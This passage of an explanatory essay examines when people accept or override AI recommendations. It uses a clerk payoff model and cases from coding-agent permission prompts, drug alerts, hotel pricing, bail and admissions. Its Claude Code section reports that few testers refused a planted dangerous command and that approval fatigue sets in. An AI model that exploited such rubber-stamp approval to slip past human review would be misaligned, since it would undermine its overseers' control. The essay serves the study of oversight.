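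The effect of pay is harder to explain with the rival theories. A fixed habit of accepting shouldn't weaken when the reward rises from 1 cent to 50 cents halfway through a session. People with such a habit also shouldn't vary their effort from case to case, as Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers did when they spent less time on statements the AI was certain about. Anchoring explains the effect slightly better, because a higher reward might make people think for longer and so move further from the anchor. But that version of anchoring already assumes that people choose how much effort to make.

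A direct test of anchoring would have everyone solve each case in full and vary only whether they saw the AI's label beforehand. Accepting the label would then save no effort, so if seeing it made people choose wrong labels more often than the AI's accuracy justified, that would be anchoring. Holstein and colleagues' data could provide a rough version of this test. Participants on standard pay who chose to solve had seen the label but had nothing to gain by copying it. If they submitted the AI's wrong label more often than the dataset's original annotators, who had worked without the AI, anchoring would be the likely reason.

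These experiments are least able to rule out habit as an alternative explanation. Participants made a few dozen decisions at most, with a tool that was new to them, and most sessions lasted less than half an hour. A clerk who has filed ten thousand reports may no longer make the meta-decision of whether to accept the AI's recommendation, check it or solve the problem alone. Even then, the habit could have begun as a sensible way to save effort, since making that decision each time takes effort too. Habit and calculation would lead to different behavior mainly when conditions changed. If the office installed a worse AI or doubled the penalty for errors, a clerk who was weighing effort against errors would adjust after learning of the change, while a clerk acting from habit would keep accepting.

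## How often people accept and override in systems in use

Clerks who accept the same share of the AI's labels without solving the reports can differ in how many reports they get right. In the earlier batch of a hundred, the clerk who checked every label solved 12 reports, accepted the other 88 labels and got about 96 reports right. A second clerk who solved 12 randomly chosen reports and accepted the other 88 labels without checking them would also have an acceptance rate of 88%, but would get about 86 right.

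In the same way, a reviewer who approves 97% of requests may be doing a perfect job if 97% of the requests are fine. If a share *b* of requests is bad, reviewers catch a share φ of the bad ones, and they also refuse a share *f* of the good ones, then

refusal rate = *b*φ + (1 − *b*)*f*.

Reviewers might refuse 3% of requests because 3% are bad and they catch them all. They might also refuse 3% when only one request in a thousand is bad, if they catch a tenth of the bad ones and refuse 3% of the harmless ones for other reasons. Telling these cases apart requires measuring φ. Testing whether effort explains the reviewers' behaviour also requires knowing how much effort it takes to accept and to refuse.

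### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic sells Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code on a user's computer. In its manual mode, the agent asks for approval before it runs commands or modifies files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so the refusal rate had more than halved. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have read fewer commands before approving them.

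Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a 97% approval rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. Its better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. All the testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

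If real users catch the same share of dangerous commands, and one command in a thousand is dangerous, only about one refusal in 220 stops a dangerous command. Even if users caught twice as many dangerous commands, the approval rate would still be 97%.

Approving a command takes one keystroke, and the agent carries on. To refuse sensibly, the user has to read the command, work out what it would do, and often tell the agent what to do instead. The testers' low catch rate is consistent with this difference in effort. But they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so their loss from an error (β) was close to zero. People working on real projects have more reason to be careful and may well catch more than 13.6%.

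Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this kind of decline approval fatigue. But a person who never tired might also refuse less often after learning that the prompts are nearly always harmless. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of danger after *n* harmless prompts, which is just under 2% after 50. The clerk, who stops checking when fewer than about 4% of labels are wrong, would have stopped checking after about two dozen harmless prompts. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

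Users are far less likely to accept a plan for a task, and reject 39% of those the agent shows them. This fits the cost account, because one plan covers a lot of work and a few minutes spent reading it can save much more time later. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan, since it can be safe and still not be what they wanted.

Approving commands becomes a burden when developers face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, even if each takes only a keystroke. By June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. The 97% excludes all these commands, so people review a smaller share of the agent's actions than readers might infer from that figure.

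Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The prompts also only partly fit the model, because they show no confidence score, which leaves the user no *p* to compare with a threshold, and because solving would mean doing the agent's work by hand. The experiment provides evidence on whether people check, but it can't test the acceptance threshold.

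### Drug warnings, where accepting takes more work

Accepting a drug warning, however, takes more work than overriding it, because the doctor has already chosen a drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings.

That also fits the cost account, but clinicians would override just as often if most warnings were useless. Many of the studies therefore had pharmacists or doctors compare a sample of overrides with patients' charts and treatment guidelines. The review includes these results from one study, by Nanji and colleagues:

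| Subject of the warning | Warnings overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergies | 77.4% | 92% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drugs | 28.6% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney warnings at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to override the allergy warnings and usually wrong to override the kidney warnings. Five of the 23 studies looked at whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients, and all five found more adverse drug effects.

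Poor warnings explain part of the high override rate. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 allergy warnings in 2023, an average of 11 for each patient who had any. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, and nearly the same share (98.5%) of the warnings about life-threatening reactions. The practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* screened out many unimportant warnings about drug interactions, and clinicians there accepted 40% of the rest. Even there, reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of overrides appropriate, although the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most.

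Clinicians may also know something that the software doesn't take into account. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes affect how their bodies break down certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such painkillers before. For all other patients, they overrode 37 of 949, or 4%. If a patient has taken the drug without trouble, the doctor has a good reason to doubt the warning. But taking a patient off a familiar drug is more work than choosing a different one at the outset, so either the doctor's knowledge of the patient or the extra work of accepting could explain the difference.

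A trial in Philadelphia in 2006–07 comes closer to isolating the effect of the effort that overriding takes. It randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to one of two responses when they tried to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that is dangerous to take with it. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*, one group got an easily dismissed pop-up, while the other couldn't continue without calling the pharmacy. Clinicians gave up the order in 13.5% of cases with the pop-up and 57.2% with the phone call, which puts the override rates at 86.5% and 42.8%. This is the best evidence from a working system that the effort of overriding changes how often people do it.

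The phone call also deterred overrides that patients needed. Penn Medicine reports that the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the phone-call group had gone without one of the drugs when they needed it, though none came to harm. Requiring extra work for every override, like the clerk's paperwork, discourages justified overrides as well as mistaken ones.

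Clinicians sometimes override a recommendation they agree with because they find it too difficult to follow. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who work for the healthcare company Altitude, describe an imaginary nurse practitioner who knows that a heart drug is the recommended treatment but has never started a patient on it, and so refers the patient to a cardiologist. If many clinicians do this, software that learns from overrides will treat the recommendation as bad and stop making it. The paper also describes an imaginary colleague of the nurse who accepts 95% of recommendations without weighing them, and argues that her acceptances are almost useless as evidence that the recommendations are good. Itggives a framework for interpreting overrides but has no data on how common each kind is.

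### Hotel managers who can leave the price alone

A hotel manager can ignore pricing software for weeks, whereas drug warnings appear while a doctor is already making a decision. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels over about 14 months. Managers could keep the old price by doing nothing, copy the recommended price with one click, or open another screen and type in a different price.

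The acceptance rate depends heavily on what one counts. These are averages across the hotels, with the main sample limited to rooms whose price had started out equal to the recommendation:

| | Main sample | All data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a price change on a given day, when the recommendation had moved by at least 10% | 14.3% | 4.6% |
| Price changes that copied the recommendation | 84.0% | 66.5% |
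| Price changes that copied it, when it had moved by at least 10% | 95.0% | 86.0% |

Managers usually accepted the recommendation when they acted, but on most days they did nothing. Recommendations changed about once a week, while prices changed about once every five weeks.

Managers were also more likely to copy a recommendation when it had changed a lot, even though large changes seem most worth checking. Garcia and colleagues attribute this to how busy managers are. Only managers with time to spare log in for a small change, and they may then work out a price themselves. After a large change, keeping the old price is so costly that even busy managers log in, but they copy the recommendation.

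The hotels are small family businesses, so the people who save effort probably also bear much of the lost revenue. Garcia and colleagues estimate that, compared with never changing prices, managers using the recommendations reduced losses from wrong prices by only 1–2%. Letting the software set prices would have reduced them by 4–36%, mostly because prices would have changed more often. These estimates come from a model that assumes managers find changing prices burdensome, so they show how large that burden would have to be but don't prove that it exists.

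Distrust may matter too. When managers set their own price, they changed it by an average of 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommended price. Garcia and colleagues think managers expect the recommended changes to be exaggerated. The software's designers earn their reputation by raising hotels' revenue, so they have a reason to recommend large changes that will get a manager's attention.

### Judges and admissions officers

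A judge at a bail hearing has to decide the case whatever an algorithm recommends. Accepting the recommendation may save some thought, but it doesn't remove the hearing. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where an algorithm recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases. The researchers calculated it for the other half as well, so they could see how often the judge would have agreed with it anyway:

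| Recommendation | Decisions that matched it, judge did not see it | Decisions that matched it, judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but in these data that is how often judges agreed with recommendations they hadn't seen. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 points, to 75.5%. An office that knew only the second figure could easily have credited the algorithm with decisions judges would have made without it.

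The model predicts a small effect when accepting saves little effort. Fear of blame explains the small effect less well, because judges released people in almost half of the cases where cash bail was recommended, even though such a release could end in a public scandal. Albright found a larger shift in Kentucky, where the recommendation may have protected judges from blame.

The judge in Wisconsin may have found the algorithm too harsh, with good reason. Following it in every case would have produced more errors, especially by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Seeing its recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate.

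There is also little sign that judges gradually accept more recommendations, as the Claude Code testers may have done. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that in Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes, the scores' influence fell over time.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether a score influenced admissions decisions at a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications, based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission. Two similarly accurate models scored every applicant, and officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants, by an average of two points. An applicant's chance of admission was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score, a difference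 small enough to be luck.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions barely depended on which number they saw. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the margin of error allows an effect of up to about one percentage point. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the higher number improved an applicant's chances by a quarter.

The officers had to read essays and recommendation letters for every applicant, whatever the score, so relying on it would have saved them little work. Overriding it had no obvious downside either, because the university set no score for admission and used the number mainly to direct officers' attention. The weak effect therefore fits the view that people accept recommendations to save work and avoid the downsides of overriding. The effect could also be weak because officers distrusted the score, or because they used it but ignored differences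 of a point or two. Lee and colleagues say the experiment can't separate ignoring the score from discounting small differences in it.

### Overrides whose results researchers could estimate

Staff at a hotline for reports of child maltreatment use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A software fault had displayed some wrong scores, which let Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compare how staff responded to right and wrong ones. Staff decisions matched the tool's recommendations more closely after it was introduced, but staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. Lee and colleagues note that this pattern held even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Staff were evidently willing to seek that approval when they had reason to disagree, probably because they had other information about the family.

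In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode 18% of an algorithm's recommendations. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release a defendant and more than half of those to detain one. The judges had information the algorithm lacked, but most of them used it badly. They could override for any reason, and they usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes.

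To find out whether these overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They based the estimate on similar defendants whom lenient judges had released. This was possible because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges would not look less skilled merely because releasing more people leads to more misconduct.

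On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, and the rest beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

Saving effort can't easily explain these bad overrides, because following the recommendation would have been at least as easy. The weaker judges seem to have given too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Angelova and colleagues see this as an overreaction to a striking event, though such a case could also remind judges how much they could be blamed for a bad release. In a survey,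 the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones put more on characteristics such as race.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court that discouraged all overrides would therefore restrain the judges whose overrides improved decisions as much as those whose overrides made them worse.

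## When accepting a less accurate answer is a mistake, and for whom

The clerk is right on 90% of reports, so accepting a label marked 80% doubles the chance of misfiling the report from 10% to 20%. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance. But accepting is also the clerk's best choice in the payoff table they start from, where it is worth 0.2 and solving is worth 0.1. Both sides of the dispute can agree on these figures, but they disagree about whether the best available choice can still be a mistake.

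Holstein and colleagues blame the incentives rather than the clerk's reasoning, because they take accuracy to be a reasonable main goal.

The obvious reply is that effort matters as well as accuracy, which is why the model subtracts it. Bansal and colleagues call the result the team's utility, and by that measure the team does better when the clerk accepts. A critic who includes effort (λ) when predicting what the clerk will do, but leaves it out when judging the clerk, has changed the standard.

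Holstein and colleagues concede that workers in low-stakes jobs may legitimately prefer to give up a modest amount of accuracy to save effort, but they say that in healthcare or criminal justice accuracy and fairness must come first, whatever workers prefer. High stakes alone can't justify that distinction, because the threshold formula already includes them. At β = 99 the clerk gives up at most half a percentage point of accuracy. The better justification is that in a hospital or a court someone else suffers from the mistake. A wrong diagnosis harms the patient, who gains nothing from the doctor's saved effort, so the doctor's own β may be far too low.

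### The clerk's threshold and the office's

Suppose the office counts only 30% of the clerk's effort, since it pays the same salary however tiring the reports are, and puts the error cost at 9 because misfiled reports spoil its safety statistics. Its preferred threshold is

0.9 − (0.3 × 0.5)/(1 + 9) = 0.885.

The worker whose injury the report describes bears none of the effort, and so has a third threshold:

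| Whose interest | Effort cost counted | Error cost | Lowest confidence worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk | 0.5 | 3 | 77.5% |
| The office | 0.15 | 9 | 88.5% |
| The injured worker | 0 | Any | 90% |

When a label is marked between 77.5% and 88.5%, the clerk accepts it, although the office would be better off if the clerk solved the report. At 80%, accepting is worth −1 to the office and solving is worth −0.15, so the office loses 0.85 when the clerk accepts, while the clerk gains 0.1. If both figures were in the same units, the office could pay the clerk to solve the report and both would be better off, provided the office could verify that the clerk had solved it.

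Between 88.5% and 90%, the office also prefers the less accurate answer. The strict accuracy standard is appropriate only for someone who bears none of the effort.

If an office had a backlog and solving one report delayed several others, it could count the clerk's time at more than its cost to the clerk. At an effort cost of 1.25, the office's threshold would fall to 77.5%, the same as the clerk's. The conflict also disappears when one person bears both the effort and the errors, as the owners of small hotels mostly do when they leave a price unchanged.

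If the clerk can also check labels, the clerk and the office disagree about the high-confidence ones instead. With the earlier figures for checking, the clerk accepts labels marked above 96% without checking them, but the office would want checks up to about 99.6%. Checking a label marked 97% would lower the clerk's utility by about 0.03 and raise the office's by about 0.18.

### How AI can make a rational worker less valuable

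Huang and colleagues build a general model of this conflict. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker gains from success, loses from failure and bears all the effort. The institution has its own gains and losses, and counts only a fraction of the worker's effort. Huang and colleagues define a worker's quality as the institution's utility from the worker's choice, so quality can fall even when the worker's skill stays the same.

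In the clerk's notation, a worker who delegates and catches a share φ of the AI's errors succeeds with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)φ*a*,

and spends the effort of checking plus an average of (1 − *p*)φλ on redoing the failures they catch.

By default, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, while failure is worth −6 to the worker and −12 to the institution. The institution also counts 30% of the worker's effort. Doing the task by hand takes an effort between 0 and 5, depending on how fast the worker is. A worker who puts effort *s*, between 0 and 1, into checking catches a share 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*) of the AI's errors, where α is the worker's ability to check.

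When a worker can't check the AI's answer at all, delegating lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. The worker values those points at 14 × 0.1 = 1.4, and so delegates if doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 in effort. This is the acceptance threshold in another form. The institution values the same ten points at 2.6 and counts effort as at most 1.5, so it never wants the worker to delegate without checking.

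The formulas give these results for five workers:

| Effort by hand | Checking ability (α) | Worker's choice | Success rate | Worker's utility, without AI → with AI | Institution's utility, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | By hand | 75% | 3.50 → 3.50 | 7.20 → 7.20 |
| 1 | 0.36 | Delegate and check | 74.3% | 3.50 → 3.52 | 7.20 → 7.05 |
| 1 | 0.60 | Delegate and check | 78.1% | 3.50 → 3.93 | 7.20 → 8.01 |
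| 2.5 | 0.15 | Delegate unchecked | 65% | 2.00 → 3.10 | 6.75 → 4.90 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | Delegate and check | 76.9% | 2.00 → 3.68 | 6.75 → 7.67 |

The workers with abilities of 0.34 and 0.36 are almost identical, yet one does every task by hand and the other delegates every task. Each delegated task changes the worker's utility by the same amount, so the worker should delegate everything if that amount is even slightly positive and nothing if it is slightly negative. At this speed, the switch happens at an ability of about 0.35, where checking effort jumps from zero to about 0.75.

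The institution loses little from that jump. It loses far more from the slow worker with an ability of 0.15, whose success rate falls from 75% to 65%. This worker knows exactly how accurate the AI is and has no bias towards it. By delegating, the worker saves 2.5 units of effort and loses 1.4 in expected results, for a net gain of 1.1, while the institution loses 1.85.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for a worker of any given speed, AI raises the institution's utility only if the worker's checking ability is above a certain level. Below that level, the institution's utility stays the same if the worker keeps doing the task by hand and falls if the worker delegates it to the AI. The proof assumes that the institution has more at stake than the worker, after allowing for the worker's effort, which the institution ignores. It also assumes that people who are better at checking end up catching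 more errors.

AI can therefore reverse the ranking of two workers. If the institution requires a utility of at least 6.4, the slow worker with a checking ability of 0.15 qualifies without AI but not with it. A still slower worker, who needs 4 units of effort by hand but has a checking ability of 0.6, qualifies only with AI, which raises their utility from 6.3 to about 7.3.

A more accurate AI can also lower the institution's utility. A fast worker with an effort of 1 and a checking ability of only 0.1 does every task by hand when the AI's success rate is 65%. If the rate rises to 70%, this worker starts delegating without checking, and the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to 6.2. If the worker wrongly believes that the AI has improved, utility falls to 4.9.

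The switches are sudden only if every task is equally hard and the AI is equally reliable on all of them. The clerk sees a different confidence on each report, so a slight change in checking ability would affect only the few reports near a cutoff. Huang and colleagues find that varying the difficulty of tasks smooths the switches, but some workers still become less valuable to the institution.

The argument so far is theoretical. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with one clinician's readings of 38 sets of chest X-rays, which they describe as a way of connecting data to the model rather than a test of it. The clinician matched the experts on every condition in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's output. The AI alone did so in 36.8%. From these figures they infer that the clinician catches 9.3% of the AI's errors, but 39.5% and 36.8% of 38 cases are 15 and 14, so the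 estimate depends on a difference of one case. They also left out cases in which the clinician seemed to reject a correct AI answer, because their model does not allow for such false alarms. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, and the AI appeared to save effort only after Huang and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the time spent using the software.

### Paying people to check

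An institution could try to close the gap by tying workers' pay to whether the final answer is right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which generalises a result by Bastani and Cachon (2025), proves that if pay depends on nothing else, the payments needed to keep people checking grow without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy.

A check changes the answer less often when the AI is more reliable, so correcting an error must matter more to justify checking. Under the clerk's formula, the clerk will check a label marked 95% if a right answer is worth at least about 3.3 units more to them than a wrong one. At 99% the difference must be at least 14 units, and at 99.9% about 140.

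Huang and colleagues also consider paying workers for checking, if the institution can observe it. In their example, the worker earns 0.2 for each unit of effort spent on checks. The slow worker with an ability of 0.15 would then start checking, but so little that they would catch only about 2% of the AI's errors. Training that worker to an ability of 0.6 would help far more, raising the institution's utility from 4.9 to about 7.7 before subtracting the cost of the training.

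### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Even when everyone agrees on the payoffs, a low score doesn't show what a person did wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, distinguishes two causes. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong cases.

The framework assumes that people answer before they see the AI's recommendation. It defines reliance as how often they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Suppose the clerk and the AI disagree on 100 reports. On 50 of them, the AI has an 80% chance of being right and the clerk 10%. On the other 50, the AI has a 30% chance and the clerk 60%. Always following the AI gives 55 right answers on average. If the clerk follows the AI on only the first 50 and keeps their own answer on the rest, the average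 rises to 70, the best possible result.

| | AI followed in the first 50 | AI followed in the other 50 | Right answers | Lost through level of reliance | Lost through poor discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 50 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the AI too often | 50 | 20 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| Follows it on the wrong cases | 25 | 25 | 45 | 0 | 25 |

Guo and colleagues separate the losses by calculating the best score a person could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person actually did. The reliance loss is the best possible score minus this score, and the discrimination loss is this score minus the person's actual score. They divide both losses by the gain available from combining the person and the AI well, which here is 70 − 55 = 15.

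A clerk who follows the AI on 50 reports in all has the ideal level of reliance, but does much worse than one who overrelies by following it on 70. Telling the first clerk to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, wouldn't help.

Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which people used an AI's help to answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. They did, but this caused very little of the loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction came closer to the right level of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

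The method may exaggerate poor discrimination. The main analysis calculates the best possible score from the same data used to evaluate people. Where nearly every case is unique, that score is close to what someone could get by knowing the answers in advance. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which avoids this problem, and reached the same conclusions.

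### Studies that assume the wrong payoffs

Guo and colleagues warn that someone who seems to use the wrong rule for following an AI may just have different payoffs from those the researcher assumed. For example, in the earlier batch of 100 reports, a clerk who accepted labels at 77.5% or above got two fewer reports right than one who accepted only at 90% or above, but had higher utility. A researcher who scored only accuracy would conclude that the first clerk relied on the AI too much. Under the clerks' actual payoffs, the first clerk used the right rule and the second relied on the AI too little.

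How many mistakes a study finds can therefore depend almost entirely on its definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines overreliance by outcome, as accepting incorrect advice. Here is how that definition compares with three others when the clerk accepts 100 labels at each confidence:

| Acceptance counts as overreliance if | 80% | 89% | 95% |
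|---|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 20 | 11 | 5 |
| The clerk was more likely to be right | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Solving was better for the clerk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solving was better for the office | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one, including the scoring rule. Of 39 studies that reported flawed decisions with AI help, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. Researchers should also judge participants by the same rule that determines their pay, since the best answer under one rule may be a mistake under another.

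Publishing the scoring rule can tell participants exactly what a right answer pays, but the researcher still can't see how tiring they find the work. Having people answer first, as Guo and colleagues assume, largely removes effort from the decision to switch. But an experiment designed this way can't show whether people are right to skip the work, which is what the clerk has to decide.

### When a confident label stops being reliable

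Bansal and colleagues' model assumes that a person fully trusts a confident AI and thinks no further about the case. They warn that in real settings "the policy that we studied can be dangerous", because an AI that has been right in the past may fail in unexpected ways when the cases, the context or the workload changes. They also warn that underestimating the harm from errors can lead to very harmful mistakes, even if everyone then follows the model correctly.

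Suppose the office starts receiving reports from warehouses that use robots, and labels marked 97% are now right only 70% of the time. Accepting one of these labels without reading the report used to be worth 0.88 to the clerk on average and is now worth −0.2. Nothing on the screen has changed, so the clerk keeps accepting them. This is a mistake even by the clerk's own payoffs, but the clerk can't know this without reading some reports.

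Checking a few labels would lose little utility and could reveal that the AI has become unreliable. If the clerk checks five of every hundred labels marked 97%, total utility falls by about 0.13 while the AI remains reliable. Once the AI becomes unreliable, those five checks have about a 75% chance of catching at least one error. If the clerk keeps accepting labels unread after that, the loss is about 64 units per hundred labels compared with checking them all. One caught error doesn't prove that the AI has become unreliable, but it is a reason to check more.

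Bansal and colleagues also worry that responsibility may shift inappropriately from the person to the AI. They say that people who routinely accept confident labels should know they are relying on the AI and take full accountability for the results. In the model, accountability makes a difference only if it makes the clerk care more about errors. If the clerk cared about them as much as the office does (β = 9), their acceptance threshold would rise from 77.5% to 85%. That would close about two thirds of the gap with the office. The rest would remain because the office doesn't count the clerk's effort.
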